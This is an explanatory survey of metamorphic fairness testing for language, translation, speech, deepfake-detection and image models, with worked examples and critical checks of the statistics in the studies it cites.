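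(error rate − median) / (median distance from the median),

and reports any word for which this is above 2 or below −2. It found an extreme case in NeuralCoref, a program for coreference resolution, which means working out which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. In 98% of the test sentences about a CEO, NeuralCoref linked "he" to the CEO but failed to link "she". The index for "CEO" was 6.5, while every other occupation was between −2 and 2.

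Soremekun and colleagues say that a word with an index above 2 has a more than 95% chance of being a true outlier if the error rates follow a normal distribution. A limit of 2 is too low for that with the formula they give. The median distance from the center of a normal distribution is about 0.67 standard deviations, so an index of 2 corresponds to 1.35 standard deviations, and about 18% of ordinary words would exceed it. "CEO" is still far outside the normal range, but an index of 2.5 might not mean much.

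The requirement behind a test can also be harder to defend for other tasks. ASTRAEA tested BERT by having it fill the blank in "The doctor took a plane to … hometown". BERT gave "his" a probability of 70% and "her" 17.9%. For a nurse, it gave "her" 69.1% and "his" 18.2%. Soremekun and colleagues explain that the right answer depends on the user's policy. One user might want equal probabilities, and another might want them to match the share of women in each occupation, which was about 44% for American doctors. BERT's answer for doctors fails by either standard. But a model that matched the workforce exactly would still give different probabilities for doctors and nurses, which would violate a strict invariance relation between occupations.

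### Editing real sentences

Testers can change the group in texts that people have already written instead of writing test sentences. *Metamorphic Testing and Certified Mitigation of Fairness Violations in NLP Models* (Ma, Wang and Liu, 2020) presents MT-NLP, a tool that does this without a hand-written list of replacements. It first uses ConceptNet, a large network of everyday concepts, to find nouns that refer to people. A noun qualifies if it is at most two "is a" links away from a word such as "human" or "person", as "policewoman" is. MT-NLP then changes the text in one of two ways.

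One way is to replace the noun by analogy. Language software commonly represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector, and words with related meanings have related vectors. MT-NLP calculates

vector("actor") − vector("male") + vector("female")

and looks up the word at the result, which should be "actress". The other way is to put an adjective in front of a neutral noun, so that "Union soldiers" becomes "Union male soldiers". A filter then removes sentences that do not read fluently.

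From 20,000 film reviews, the tool produced 174,183 changed texts, 82% of which had an added adjective. It found 2,874 gender violations in five sentiment systems, including 441 in commercial services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. For example, Amazon's service changed a label from negative to positive when "uncle" became "aunt". Ma, Wang and Liu found more violations in the two models they had trained themselves, but the commercial services accepted only shorter texts, so the tool tested them on about a sixth as many. Amazon's violation rate (0.69% of texts tested) was slightly higher than that of one of the researchers' own models (0.64%).

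Adding an adjective is also a weak test for gender bias. A model that changes its label when "soldiers" becomes "male soldiers" may be reacting to the odd phrase or to any mention of sex. Comparing "male soldiers" with "female soldiers" would be a better test.

### From Jake to Julia

BiasFinder, the tool that Asyrofi and colleagues developed, turns real reviews into templates. One of their examples is a text in which Jake, "with all his knowledge of the great outdoors", fails to notice a danger and walks into a mine shaft full of gas. BiasFinder processes it as follows:

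1. Named entity recognition, a standard technique for finding names in text, identifies "Jake" as a person.
2. Coreference resolution groups the expressions that refer to the same thing. Here it puts "Jake", "his" and "He" together.
3. BiasFinder checks that only one group refers to a person, and that everything in the group is a name, a gendered pronoun or a phrase built around a gendered noun, such as "that guy from 'Blade Runner'". If not, it discards the text, because the coreference program may have split one person into two.
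4. It replaces each expression with a placeholder that records its grammatical role. "Jake" becomes a gap for a name, "his" a gap for a possessive pronoun and "He" a gap for a subject pronoun.
5. It fills the gaps with 30 common American male names and matching pronouns, then with 30 female names and matching pronouns. One of the results is a text about Julia, "her" knowledge and what "She" does next. BiasFinder uses only names that belong to one gender everywhere.
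6. It runs the sentiment model on every version, and reports each pair of a male and a female version with different labels as a violation.

BiasFinder changes only the words that mark gender, although Asyrofi and colleagues describe their relation as counterfactual fairness. Making the pronouns agree, like changing "husband" to "wife", only keeps the text consistent. BiasFinder does not account for what else would have been different about the hike if Jake had been a woman.

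The check in step 3 makes the templates more reliable but excludes many reviews, including any that name both an actor and a director. The coreference program in step 2 is NeuralCoref, which ASTRAEA found to be much worse at linking "she" to a CEO. BiasFinder may therefore select its test texts with a tool that handles men and women differently.

BiasFinder has two other versions. The country-of-origin version swaps names from 26 countries and keeps the gender the same. The occupation version replaces a job title with each of 79 others and first removes any description in front of the title, so that a "race car driver" does not become a "race car secretary".

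A clumsy edit can change a model's prediction by itself, so Asyrofi and colleagues asked two native English speakers to rate the fluency of the texts from 1 to 3. BiasFinder's gender changes averaged 2.61, compared with 2.03 for MT-NLP. Its country changes got a perfect 3, but its occupation changes averaged only 1.77, which is below the scale's midpoint of 2. One occupation change turned the "driver of the tour car" into its "secretary". Asyrofi and colleagues call 1.77 passable because they take 1.5 as the midpoint. The raters agreed only moderately, and one gave the occupation changes an average of 1.46.

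To compare the tools, Asyrofi and colleagues trained five language models on film reviews and the same five on tweets, which gave ten sentiment models. The table shows the total gender violations across the five models trained on each dataset. The last column shows the number of violations per model run.

| Models trained on | Tool | Test sentences | Violations | Violations per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
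| Film reviews | BiasFinder | 153,866 | 42,349 | 55 |
| Film reviews | Equity Evaluation Corpus | 8,400 | 22,942 | 546 |
| Film reviews | MT-NLP | 285,976 | 4,530 | 3 |
| Tweets | BiasFinder | 63,104 | 124,417 | 394 |
| Tweets | Equity Evaluation Corpus | 8,400 | 2,110 | 50 |
| Tweets | MT-NLP | 59,462 | 4,028 | 14 |

Asyrofi and colleagues conclude from the total counts that BiasFinder is better at exposing gender bias. But on film reviews, it used 18 times as many sentences as the Equity Evaluation Corpus and found less than twice as many violations. (The comparison left out the corpus's 240 neutral sentences, which have no right answer for a model that must choose between positive and negative.) MT-NLP's low counts can be explained by how few pairs it could form. It made about three versions of each text, which gives only a few pairs per text, while BiasFinder could form up to 900.

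### Why the number of pairs misleads

Counting pairs makes it hard to tell whether a model reacts to gender or just to particular names. Suppose a model gives a review a positive label with most names, but a negative one with 3 of the 30 male names and 3 of the 30 female names. It treats the two groups alike, with 10% negative labels each. The tester compares every male version with every female one, which gives 30 × 30 = 900 pairs. The 3 negative male versions differ from the 27 positive female ones, and the 3 negative female versions differ from the 27 positive male ones:

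3 × 27 + 3 × 27 = 162 violations, or 18% of the pairs.

Suppose a second model gives a positive label with every male name and a negative one with 5 of the 30 female names. Only female names get negative labels, but there are only 5 × 30 = 150 violations. Ranking the models by violations would make the one that treats the groups equally look worse.

The 162 pairs are still violations of the invariance relation, and a model whose label for a film review depends on whether the hero is called Benedetto has a fault. But the count does not show that the fault is related to gender. One way to check is to compare names of the same gender. In the even-handed model, 81 of the 435 possible pairs of male names (18.6%) also get different labels, about the same as the rate between genders. By contrast, Yang and colleagues found a review for which every cross-gender pair is a violation and no same-gender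 pair is. The review, of a film by the musician Dee Snider, was positive, and a BERT model labelled it positive with all 30 male names they tried and negative with all 30 female ones.

The number of pairs also depends on how many alternatives there are. With 79 occupations, a single review gives 3,081 pairs, which helps explain why BiasFinder reported 723,416 occupation violations on film reviews but only 42,349 for gender. The occupation changes were also the least fluent. BiasFinder seems to have counted these pairs twice, once in each order. All 20 published counts for occupation and country are even, which would happen by chance about one time in a million.

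### Comparing the groups

BiasRV, a tool that Yang and colleagues built on top of BiasFinder, compares whole groups of versions instead of pairs. It monitors a sentiment model in use and raises an alarm when the model treats the male and female versions of an incoming text differently. The requirement, which they call distributional fairness, is

|share of female versions labelled positive − share of male versions labelled positive| ≤ α,

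with α normally set to 0.10. The even-handed model above has a difference of 0 and passes. The model that penalises 5 of the 30 female names has a difference of 16.7 percentage points and fails.

Running 60 extra versions of every text takes a lot of computation, so BiasRV first runs four of each gender, chosen at random. It runs the rest only if the labels for these eight differ. This cut the extra work of analysing the versions by 73.8% but missed 6.7% of the biased predictions. BiasRV will never miss a case like the Dee Snider review, but it can easily miss a mild one. If only 5 of the 30 female names cause a negative label, there is a 46% chance that none of them is among the four chosen.

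Yang and colleagues sent 25,000 film reviews to a BERT model that was 92% accurate. BiasRV could make male and female versions of 3,042 of them and raised an alarm for 15 of those, or about 0.5%. This is much less alarming than the thousands of violating pairs in the BiasFinder experiment, although the model and training were not identical.

Even these alarms can be due to chance, because 30 names are a small sample. Suppose that 10% of all names change the model's prediction for a particular review, regardless of gender. If a tester picks 30 male and 30 female names at random, the two groups will differ by more than 10 percentage points about 13% of the time. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) makes the related criticism that metamorphic testing typically reports violations without measuring whether differences between groups are statistically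 significant. BiasRV measures a difference but compares it with a fixed limit and ignores its direction. To find out whether a model tends to favour one gender, a tester would have to average the signed differences over many texts.

### Smoothing the answer

A tool that generates changed versions of a text can also use them to correct the model. Ma, Wang and Liu add a layer that runs the model on the original text and its k changed versions, then replaces the model's output with a weighted average of all the outputs. The layer needs no access to the model's internals, so it also works with a commercial service.

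They state the guarantee as (ε, k)-fairness. A smoothed model f satisfies it for a given text if there are k changed versions for which

f(x) ≤ e^ε × f(x′)

whenever x and x′ are any two texts from the set containing the original and those versions. The number ε controls how far apart the outputs can be. At ε = 0, they must all be equal. At ε = 0.1, none can be more than about 10.5% higher than another. A larger k means that the guarantee covers more versions.

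The method borrows from randomized response, a survey technique in which people sometimes give a random answer so that nobody can be sure what their true answer was. Weights in that style show how smoothing can meet the bound. If y₀, …, y_k are the model's original outputs, which cannot be negative, let the smoothed output for version i be

f(xᵢ) = (e^ε × yᵢ + the sum of the other k outputs) / (e^ε + k).

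Each output has e^ε times as much weight in its own average as in any other. So no term, and therefore no total, can be more than e^ε times as large in one average as in another.

Suppose a model gives a review a score of 0.40 with "uncle" and 0.70 with "aunt", and labels anything above 0.50 as positive. With ε = 0.1 and only these two versions, the smoothed scores are 0.54 and 0.56, so both versions are labeled positive. With ε = 2, they are 0.44 and 0.66, so the labels still differ. The guarantee still holds, because it limits the ratio between the scores and does not require them to fall on the same side of the cutoff.

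In the experiments, smoothing with ε = 0.1 removed more than 98% of the violations on average. Retraining one of the models on the changed texts removed 76.6%, and smoothing removed more than that on the same model as long as ε was below 1.8. Even at ε = 10, where the original output gets almost all the weight, smoothing removed 99.3% of the violations in Google's service. This surprisingly high figure is due to how the service labelled texts. It labelled a text neutral only if its score was exactly zero, and most of its violations involved a change to "neutral", so shifting the score by as little as 0.001 was enough to remove them.

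Smoothing takes more computing. Each text had about ten changed versions on average, so a smoothed prediction takes about eleven runs, although they can run at the same time. A more basic limit is that the guarantee covers only the versions the tool generates, so it does not apply to changing "uncle" to "aunt" if MT-NLP never makes that change. *Individual Fairness Revisited* (2020) describes a broader guarantee for models whose inputs are lists of numbers. It adapts randomized smoothing, which averages a model's outputs over random changes to the input, and proves that the smoothed model satisfies individual fairness for every pair of inputs, given a chosen measure of distance. To apply this to text, somebody would first have to define a distance between sentences.

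### Unfair translations and bad ones

A translation program returns a sentence instead of a label, and two translations can differ without either being wrong. Even when their meanings differ, the cause may be poor translation rather than bias. In *Fairness Testing of Machine Translation Systems*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) try to distinguish bias from poor translation with a tool called FairMT.

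FairMT uses BiasFinder's method to create pairs of English sentences, one with a male name and one with a female name, and has both translated into Chinese. A language model called SBERT converts each translation into a vector that represents its meaning. FairMT marks the pair as a possible violation if the similarity of the two vectors is below a threshold, such as 0.80.

Next, FairMT repeats the test on words unrelated to gender. It replaces one such word at a time with a near-synonym, creating up to five new versions of each sentence, and compares their translations with the original translations. If any of these changes also pushes the similarity below the threshold, FairMT treats the translator as unreliable for that sentence and discards the pair.

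One pair FairMT discarded came from Google Translate. The sentence said that Mildred's promise of spending cuts was not likely to create jobs. When "Mildred" was changed to "Zachary", the Chinese translation dropped "not" and said that Zachary promised the cuts. But the translation also dropped "not" when the name stayed Mildred and "additional" was changed to "extra". In a pair that FairMT kept, Google correctly translated a sentence calling it "unlikely that feminism played any role in President Emily's decision". When "Emily" was changed to "Lance", the translation said that feminism did play a role.

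Sun and colleagues tested Google Translate and two other translators, T5 and Transformer, on 36,514 gender pairs made from news commentary. They also read a sample of 50 of the remaining violations for each translator, and judged whether the translations really differed in meaning and whether the difference was unfair to one gender. These are the results at a threshold of 0.80, with Google's translations dating from 2023:

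| Translator | Possible violations | Left after the second test | Real difference in meaning | Unfair to one gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 283 | 211 | 36 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| T5 | 1,019 | 622 | 46 of 50 | 16 of 50 |
| Transformer | 1,296 | 913 | 45 of 50 | 10 of 50 |

The second test removed between a quarter and two fifths of the candidates, but human readers judged that most of those left for T5 and Transformer were still not discrimination. Multiplying each count by the share judged unfair gives about 135 unfair pairs for Google, 199 for T5 and 183 for Transformer. Transformer has more than four times as many violations as Google in the raw results, but only about a third more after this correction, and even this gap is uncertain because the samples are small.

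The second test also leaves out the most relevant comparison, which is to replace "Emily" with another woman's name. If the translation went wrong for both "Lance" and "Carolyn", the problem would be the name and not the gender, as in the example of the 30 male and 30 female names. FairMT also discards sentences that are both badly and unfairly translated.

### Does the wording decide the result?

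Critics doubt that template tests measure a stable property of a model. Preethi Seshadri and colleagues found in 2022 that rewording a template changes the bias it measures. In the BiasFinder experiment, five models were trained on film reviews. The one based on Google's ALBERT had the fewest gender violations on the Equity Evaluation Corpus, with 2,678, but the most with BiasFinder, with 14,966. The choice of test would therefore change which model a company picked as the least biased. It also changed which training data looked worse. Models trained on film reviews had about eleven times as many violations as those trained on tweets when tested with the corpus, but about a third as many when tested with BiasFinder.

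Some of this may come from the models' training data. A model trained on long reviews may behave erratically on a sentence such as "My sister feels angry" because it has seen few like it. The corpus then measures how the model handles unfamiliar text, which matters little to someone who will only use the model on reviews. BiasFinder's templates come from the same kind of text as the training data, so its results are probably more relevant to that user, if the tester compares groups rather than pairs.

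Another criticism is that the pairs themselves can be faulty. Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues found in 2021 that many pairs in published bias benchmarks are ill-formed, so a different output for the two sentences need not be a sign of bias. The tools for editing real text make similar mistakes. Sun and colleagues checked 100 of FairMT's gender pairs by hand and found one faulty pair, in which "She has been called the Queen of Elections" had become a sentence about a man. FairMT reported violations in only 0.6% of Google's pairs, so even a 1% error rate could account for a large part of the result if faulty pairs are more likely than others to produce different translations. Faulty pairs may be one reason the readers rejected 18 of the 50 Google violations they examined.

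Soremekun and colleagues respond to some of these criticisms. A grammar checker accepted 97.4% of ASTRAEA's sentences, and in a study with 205 people, their scores for making sense were 81% as high as those of human-written sentences. More importantly, the researchers tested whether the results carry over to other wording. They retrained sentiment models on new sentences containing the words that had caused the most errors, which reduced violations by 76% on average. The retrained models also had 45% fewer violations on Winogender, a set of hand-written sentences that don't follow ASTRAEA's grammar. The artificial sentences had therefore exposed a problem that also affects other text, although the smaller improvement suggests that part of what the models learned was specific to ASTRAEA's grammar.

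Newer tools apply the same ideas to large language models, whose free-text answers add difficulties. *GenFair* (2025) tests two such models by comparing the tone of each model's answers to the original and follow-up prompts. It makes each model always choose its most likely next word, so that the same prompt gives the same answer. One of its metamorphic relations replaces every sensitive attribute in the prompt with a comparable one and keeps the rest of the scenario identical, which corresponds to the invariance relation. Others remove or negate the attributes, and these have the same weakness as MT-NLP's "male soldiers". A model may reasonably answer a person who mentions being a disabled veteran differently from one who mentions nothing, so a change in tone after a removal is weaker evidence of discrimination than a change after a swap.

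## Speech and images

Changing a speaker's apparent sex in a recording is harder than swapping a word in a text, because pitch, resonance and accent all carry information about the speaker, and changing only one of them may not be enough. Photographs have the same problem. Some testers use a generative model to change the person's apparent sex, race or age, then apply the invariance relation as before. Others apply the same neutral distortion, such as background noise, to recordings from different groups and expect the system's performance to fall by the same amount for each group.

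### The same noise for everyone

*AequeVox* (Rajan, Udeshi and Chattopadhyay, 2022) presents a tool of that name for testing speech recognition services, which turn speech into text. A service that works equally well for everyone in a quiet room may still fail one group on a bad phone line. AequeVox therefore applies eight kinds of distortion at various settings, including added noise, clipping, lost pieces of the recording, and filters that remove high or low frequencies. It needs no human transcript, because it compares two services with each other:

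1. Run both services on recordings from two groups, such as native and non-native speakers of English.
2. Measure how far the two texts for each recording differ, using the edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other.
3. Distort all the recordings in the same way and repeat the measurement.
4. Calculate how much the disagreement grew for each group, and report a violation if the difference in growth exceeds a threshold.

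In one example, the disagreement rises by 2 for one group (from 2 to 4) and by 21 for the other (from 4 to 25).

If two transcripts are 25 edits apart, the services must have made at least 25 errors between them, because correcting all of the first service's errors and then introducing all of the second's would turn the first transcript into the second. But matching transcripts are weak evidence of accuracy, since both services may mishear a word in the same way. The method also doesn't show which service got worse.

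Rajan and colleagues tested speech recognition services from Google, Microsoft and IBM in pairs. They found 109% more violations against non-native speakers than against native ones, 156.9% more against Nigerian speakers than against speakers from the English Midlands, and 528.5% more against women than against men. The last figure counts comparisons in which the gap exceeded the threshold, so it doesn't show that the services misheard six times as many words from women. If accuracy fell slightly more for women in 63 comparisons and slightly more for men in 10, there would be 530% more violations against women even if the average gap was tiny. Each group also had only 4 to 32 clips, so a few unusual recordings could decide a comparison.

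A failure matters only if people can still understand the distorted speech. Listeners rated 82.9% of the distortions above 7 out of 10 for comprehensibility, and the lowest rating was 6.78. However, the same distortion may damage some voices more than others. For instance, a filter that removes high frequencies may take more information from a high voice than from a deep one.

### Equal and unequal degradation

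The invented services below show what this kind of test can detect. The figures are the percentage of words each service gets wrong.

| Service | Group | Quiet | Noisy | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Native speakers | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| A | Non-native speakers | 25 | 35 | 10 |
| B | Native speakers | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| B | Non-native speakers | 5 | 35 | 30 |
| C | Native speakers | 10 | 40 | 30 |
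| C | Non-native speakers | 80 | 95 | 15 |

Service B fails the test, and a comparison in a quiet room would have missed the problem. Service A passes because its performance falls equally for both groups, although it is much worse for non-native speakers in both conditions. Service C fails, but native speakers wrongly appear to be the disadvantaged group because the service already gets 80% of non-native speakers' words wrong and has little room to make more errors.

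The verdict on service A also depends on measuring the increase in error rates by subtraction. A tester who divided the rates instead would find that native speakers' error rate tripled while non-native speakers' rose by only 40%. Testers should therefore report the starting error rates along with the increases.

### Make-up on men and women

Pu, Kuan and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Evaluation in Deepfake Detection Models using Metamorphic Testing*, applied a similar relation to MesoInception-4, a neural network that detects deepfakes (images in which software has altered a person's face). They located the eyes, cheeks and lips in each image, coloured them to imitate make-up, and expected the network's decisions to stay the same. The test set had 965 images of each sex. Unlike AequeVox, the study used labels, because the dataset records which images are fake.

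| Make-up | Accuracy, men | Accuracy, women | Fall, men | Fall, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 90.1% | | |
| Adapted to the image's colours | 63.4% | 71.1% | 23.0 | 19.0 |
| Light | 53.2% | 61.4% | 33.2 | 28.7 |
| Medium | 53.9% | 63.4% | 32.5 | 26.8 |
| Heavy | 59.9% | 73.7% | 26.5 | 16.4 |
| Light, lips only | 54.8% | 61.9% | 31.6 | 28.2 |

The paper's text gives the fall for adapted make-up as around 4% for both sexes, but 4 points is the difference between the fall for men and the fall for women. With this many images, a difference of that size could easily be chance. The 10-point difference for heavy make-up is much harder to attribute to chance.

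Accuracy also understates the problem. With light digital make-up added, the network classified nearly every image as real, which is enough for an accuracy of about 50% when half the images are real. The share of deepfakes it detected fell from 90.2% to 6.5% for men and from 92.2% to 24.3% for women, so someone could use such make-up to evade the detector.

The gap between men and women is less clearly a sign of gender bias. Pu and colleagues describe make-up as adding feminine features, so it is not a neutral distortion like noise. Many of the women may already have been wearing make-up in the original images, and if so, the edit changed their faces less than the men's. The network may also have been trained on few images of men with eyeshadow.

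### Changing the face itself

A tester who wants to know whether a system reacts to skin tone can try to change only the skin tone. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, did this for software that classifies faces as male or female. They used StyleGAN2, a generative model that turns a latent vector into a realistic face of a person who doesn't exist. Their method works as follows:

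1. Generate 5,000 faces, and ask people to rate each one for skin tone, apparent gender, hair length, age and several other attributes.
2. For each attribute, fit a linear formula that predicts the rating from the latent vector. The formula's weights give the direction in which to move the vector to change that attribute.
3. Correct each direction so that moving along it does not change the predicted ratings for the other attributes.
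4. Generate sets of eight matching faces, one for each combination of light or dark skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance.
5. Ask people to rate these faces too, and use their ratings instead of the intended values.

Step 3 is necessary because attributes are correlated in the model's training photographs. Before the correction, shortening a person's hair also made the face more masculine. Let h and g be the directions for hair length and gender, each scaled to length 1. If h·g = 0.5, every step along h moves the gender score by half a step. With only these two attributes, the corrected direction is

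v = h − (h·g)g.

Since v·g = h·g − h·g = 0, moving along v changes the hair and leaves the predicted gender alone.

The correction covers only attributes that somebody has rated, and it works only as well as the linear formulas do. Lengthening a man's hair still sometimes gave him a beard. Turning a dark-skinned man into a woman tended to add earrings, which nobody had rated, and a classifier might use the earrings to get the answer right. *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) reports the same problem in an earlier test of software that detects smiles, where adding heavy make-up also changed the hair.

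Editing one attribute of an image should sometimes change others too. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024) gives the example of making a woman look older. A naive edit may wrongly turn her into a man, but her hair should probably change, because ageing causes grey hair. An editing method that relies only on correlations can't determine how much her hair should change. The same problem arises when changing a person's sex in a record means that "husband" should become "wife", but an image has no single field to correct.

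The best safeguard is to have people check the edits. *CounterFace* (2024) criticises earlier methods for checking their edits too little or not at all. It presents a set of artificial faces for testing face recognition, covering 20 attributes and eight demographic groups. The checks need not be expensive. Balakrishnan and colleagues collected about 520,000 ratings at 1.2 cents each, for roughly $6,200 in total.

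The two classifiers they had trained made the most errors on dark-skinned women when tested on real photographs of members of parliament from Africa and Scandinavia. On the generated faces, skin tone had a negligible effect, but gender, hair length, facial hair, make-up and age all mattered. Almost none of the light-skinned women in the parliamentary photographs had short hair, so errors caused by short hair looked like errors caused by dark skin.

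The generated faces suggest repairing the classifiers by adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races to the training data. But the classifiers will still make more errors on dark-skinned women if a larger share of them have short hair. StyleGAN2 was also trained mostly on white faces, so its dark-skinned faces may lack features that would confuse a classifier in real photographs.

A clean edit can reveal unfairness that the noise test for speech misses. If a tester changed only a speaker's accent and service A then recognised fewer words, the service would fail the edit test, even though its errors grow equally with noise.

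### Asking for a neutral change

Image generators can edit a photograph according to a written instruction, so a tester can check whether a neutral instruction changes a protected attribute of the person shown. *New Job, New Gender?* (Wang, Wan et al., 2024) presents BiasPainter, a tool that takes a photograph of a person, asks for "a person who is a lawyer", and compares the person's apparent sex, age and skin tone before and after the edit. This is not quite a metamorphic relation by the formal definition, because it compares an output with its own input instead of comparing two runs. Like metamorphic testing, however, it avoids the oracle problem, because the tester doesn't need to know what the correct picture of a lawyer looks like.

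Wang and colleagues used 54 photographs, three for each combination of three races, two sexes and three age groups. They combined these with 228 prompts about professions, personality traits, objects and activities, which gave 12,312 edited images for each of six generators. BiasPainter scores each image as follows:

- **Gender:** +1 if a man becomes a woman, −1 if a woman becomes a man, and 0 otherwise.
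- **Age:** the change in estimated age, divided by 25 years.
- **Race:** the change in the average brightness of the skin, divided by 20 grey levels, with positive values for lighter skin.

The score for a word is the average over its images. "Nurse" scored +1.0 for gender with Stable Diffusion 2.1, and "pilot" scored −1.0 with Midjourney. These scores can't be averages over all 54 photographs. Only 27 show men, so even if every man became a woman, the average would be 0.5. In the paper's list of the most biased words, every gender score is a multiple of one ninth, which suggests that each comes from only nine photographs, probably of one sex. Changes in opposite directions cancel out in the average, as they do in the group discrimination score.

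The race score is the least reliable of the three because brightness depends on lighting as well as skin. The generator InstructPix2Pix scored −2.18 for "bartender", meaning that faces became about 44 grey levels darker. The white and Black people in the original photographs differed by only 30 levels on average. The generator may have darkened people's skin or placed them in a dimly lit bar.

Some of the prompts may not be neutral either. "Childish" made people look 29 years younger in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and a user who typed that word might want a younger face. Ten annotators rated each word's relevance to race, gender or age from 1 to 5, but only words averaging above 3 were removed.

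Five people checked a sample of 300 image pairs, and BiasPainter's verdicts matched theirs 90.8% of the time. For age and skin tone, the sample included only pairs with a large change or almost none, so the tool is probably less accurate on the cases in between.

### Newer image editors

In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) combined the neutral request with a comparison between groups. They chose 84 portraits, one for each combination of seven races, two sexes and six age groups, and paired each with 20 prompts that did not mention race, skin tone or gender. Three recent editors, FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit, produced 5,040 images. Two AI models then scored the changes.

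The editors lightened the skin in 62–71% of the images. The rate was 72–75% for Indian and Black people, compared with 44% for white people. The person's apparent race changed in 14% of the images of Indian people and 1% of those of white people. Part of each gap may have the same cause as service C's misleading result. Pale skin cannot be lightened as much, and an editor that makes everyone look white cannot change the apparent race of someone who already looks white.

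The AI judges also rated lightening higher than people did. On a sample of 500 images, using a scale where 3 means no change, the AI judges' average scores for the three editors were between 3.46 and 3.64, while the human averages were between 3.18 and 3.22. The human ratings still differed significantly by race, so the disparity seems real, but the headline percentages are probably too high.

Seo and colleagues also tried describing the person's appearance in the prompt. They report that this reduced FLUX.2-dev's race-change score by 1.48 points for Black people and 0.06 for white people. The reported reductions average 0.87 points across the seven races, but the largest possible average reduction was 0.62, because the editor's average score was 1.62 and the lowest possible score is 1. The reported reductions may cover only a subset of the images.

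### When the voice and the topic disagree

*Voice or Stereotype?* (Liu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) tested models that listen to speech and answer in speech, including OpenAI's GPT-4o-audio and Google's Gemini 2.5, by keeping the voice fixed and changing what it said. In 180 recordings, synthetic male and female voices read passages in English, Spanish and Mandarin on stereotypically masculine, neutral or feminine topics. The passages contained no words that revealed the speaker's gender. When a model has to name the speaker's gender, its answer should not depend on the topic.

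A speech synthesiser might read a passage about nurseries in a more feminine voice, so changing the topic would also change the protected attribute. To rule this out, Liu and colleagues first ran two gender classifiers on the recordings, and both identified the intended gender of every voice.

All five models failed. Each step from masculine to neutral to feminine content multiplied the odds of the answer "female" by between 1.7 and 24, depending on the model. If a model calls a male voice female 10% of the time when the topic is neutral (odds of 1 to 9), a feminine topic would raise that share to 16% with a multiplier of 1.7 and to 73% with a multiplier of 24. The worst model got the speaker's gender wrong in 90% of cases when the topic clashed with the voice, and in 2% when they matched.

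Liu and colleagues also asked the models to repeat or reword the passages, and measured whether a feminine topic made the output voice more feminine. They found no such effect, but these models answer in a fixed voice regardless of speaker or topic, so an auditor who checked only the output voice would have passed all five models.

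## Language models whose answers vary from run to run

A sentiment model returns one of a few labels, so a tester can easily see whether two outputs match. A chat model that gives career advice to a man and then to a woman will almost always write two different texts. It would probably also do so if the same man asked twice, because these models normally choose each next word at random, favouring more likely words. Before applying the invariance relation, a tester therefore has to decide which differences between two texts matter and estimate how many of them would appear by chance.

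### What counts as the same answer

A model might tell a man "Apply for the senior post now" and tell a woman "Wait a year, then apply for the senior post". The answers share most of their words and sound equally friendly, but the advice is different. If the model instead tells her "Go for that promotion straight away", it gives her the same advice as the man in different words. Every method of comparing answers misjudges some pairs like these.

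The strictest method compares the answers word for word. METAL, a 2024 framework by Sangwon Hyun and colleagues, sends a model a question such as how to reduce stress, then sends it again after a statement that the person asking is agender. The pair passes only if the two answers are identical or one contains the other. *AI-Driven Fairness Testing of Large Language Models*, a pilot study by Romero-Arjona, Parejo and colleagues for a tool called Meta-Fair, tried this check on three models. The study's figures imply that the check flagged all 30 pairs, although human reviewers found bias in only 13.

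Testers can avoid free text by asking the model for a label, such as whether a comment is positive or negative. Labels are easy to compare, but they leave out reasons and advice. When two labels are almost equally likely, any small change may also switch the model's answer from one to the other.

Another option is to run a classifier on each answer and compare the results. Reddy, Srinivasan and Kanewala (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing for Fairness Evaluation in Large Language Models*, compared sentiment (positive or negative) and tone (emotions such as happiness, anger or fear). This method would miss the difference between "apply now" and "wait a year" if both answers sound cheerful. It can also flag two dry, factual answers, because the classifier may have little basis for choosing an emotion for either. On Meta's LLaMA 3, most relations produced between 1,500 and 2,500 tone violations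 but fewer than 500 sentiment violations. Reddy and colleagues conclude that tone is more sensitive to unfairness, but tone also has more categories, so two answers have more ways to differ by chance.

Semantic similarity, which FairMT uses for translations, attempts to compare the meaning of two answers. The score is usually the cosine of the angle between the answers' vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. Typical errors are flagging harmless changes of wording and missing a small word, such as "not", that reverses the meaning of a long answer.

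The choice of program for comparing answers can matter more than the choice of model. In *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Parziale, Catolino and colleagues (2025) tried three such programs for their tool CAFFE on 10,858 pairs of answers from each of three models, with a threshold of 0.9. With latent semantic analysis, which is based on the words that tend to occur together, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini failed 75% of the pairs, Mistral 7B 89% and LLaMA 2 93%. With vectors from BERT, all three failed fewer than 10%. They chose latent semantic analysis because it found the most violations, but they had no human judgements to show which were real. They accept that two answers can differ without being unfair, and leave the tester to make the final decision.

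The paper uses a similarity threshold of 0.9 partly because fairness researchers often tolerate a deviation of 0.1 from perfect equality. That convention is hard to apply to text, since a similarity of 0.9 does not mean that one group fares 10% worse. GPT-4o mini's answers to questions had an average similarity of 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.13, and 71% of the pairs failed. At 0.7, the threshold in the paper's worked example, roughly a quarter would fail if the scores followed a normal distribution.

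### Models as judges

A tester can also show both answers to another language model and ask whether they reveal bias. Unlike a similarity score, that model can in principle detect that "wait a year" is worse advice. Romero-Arjona and colleagues compared GPT-4's classifications with those of two human reviewers. Averaged over the relations, GPT-4's precision (the share of flagged cases that the reviewers also considered biased) was between 85.5% and 97.6%, depending on the model under test. Its recall (the share of biased cases that it flagged) was only 42% to 53%.

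A judge like this understates how common bias is. If it flags 20 of 100 pairs with a precision of 90%, 18 of those are biased. If its recall is 50%, it missed another 18, so the true total is 36. A tester can make this correction only after people check a sample that includes pairs the judge passed.

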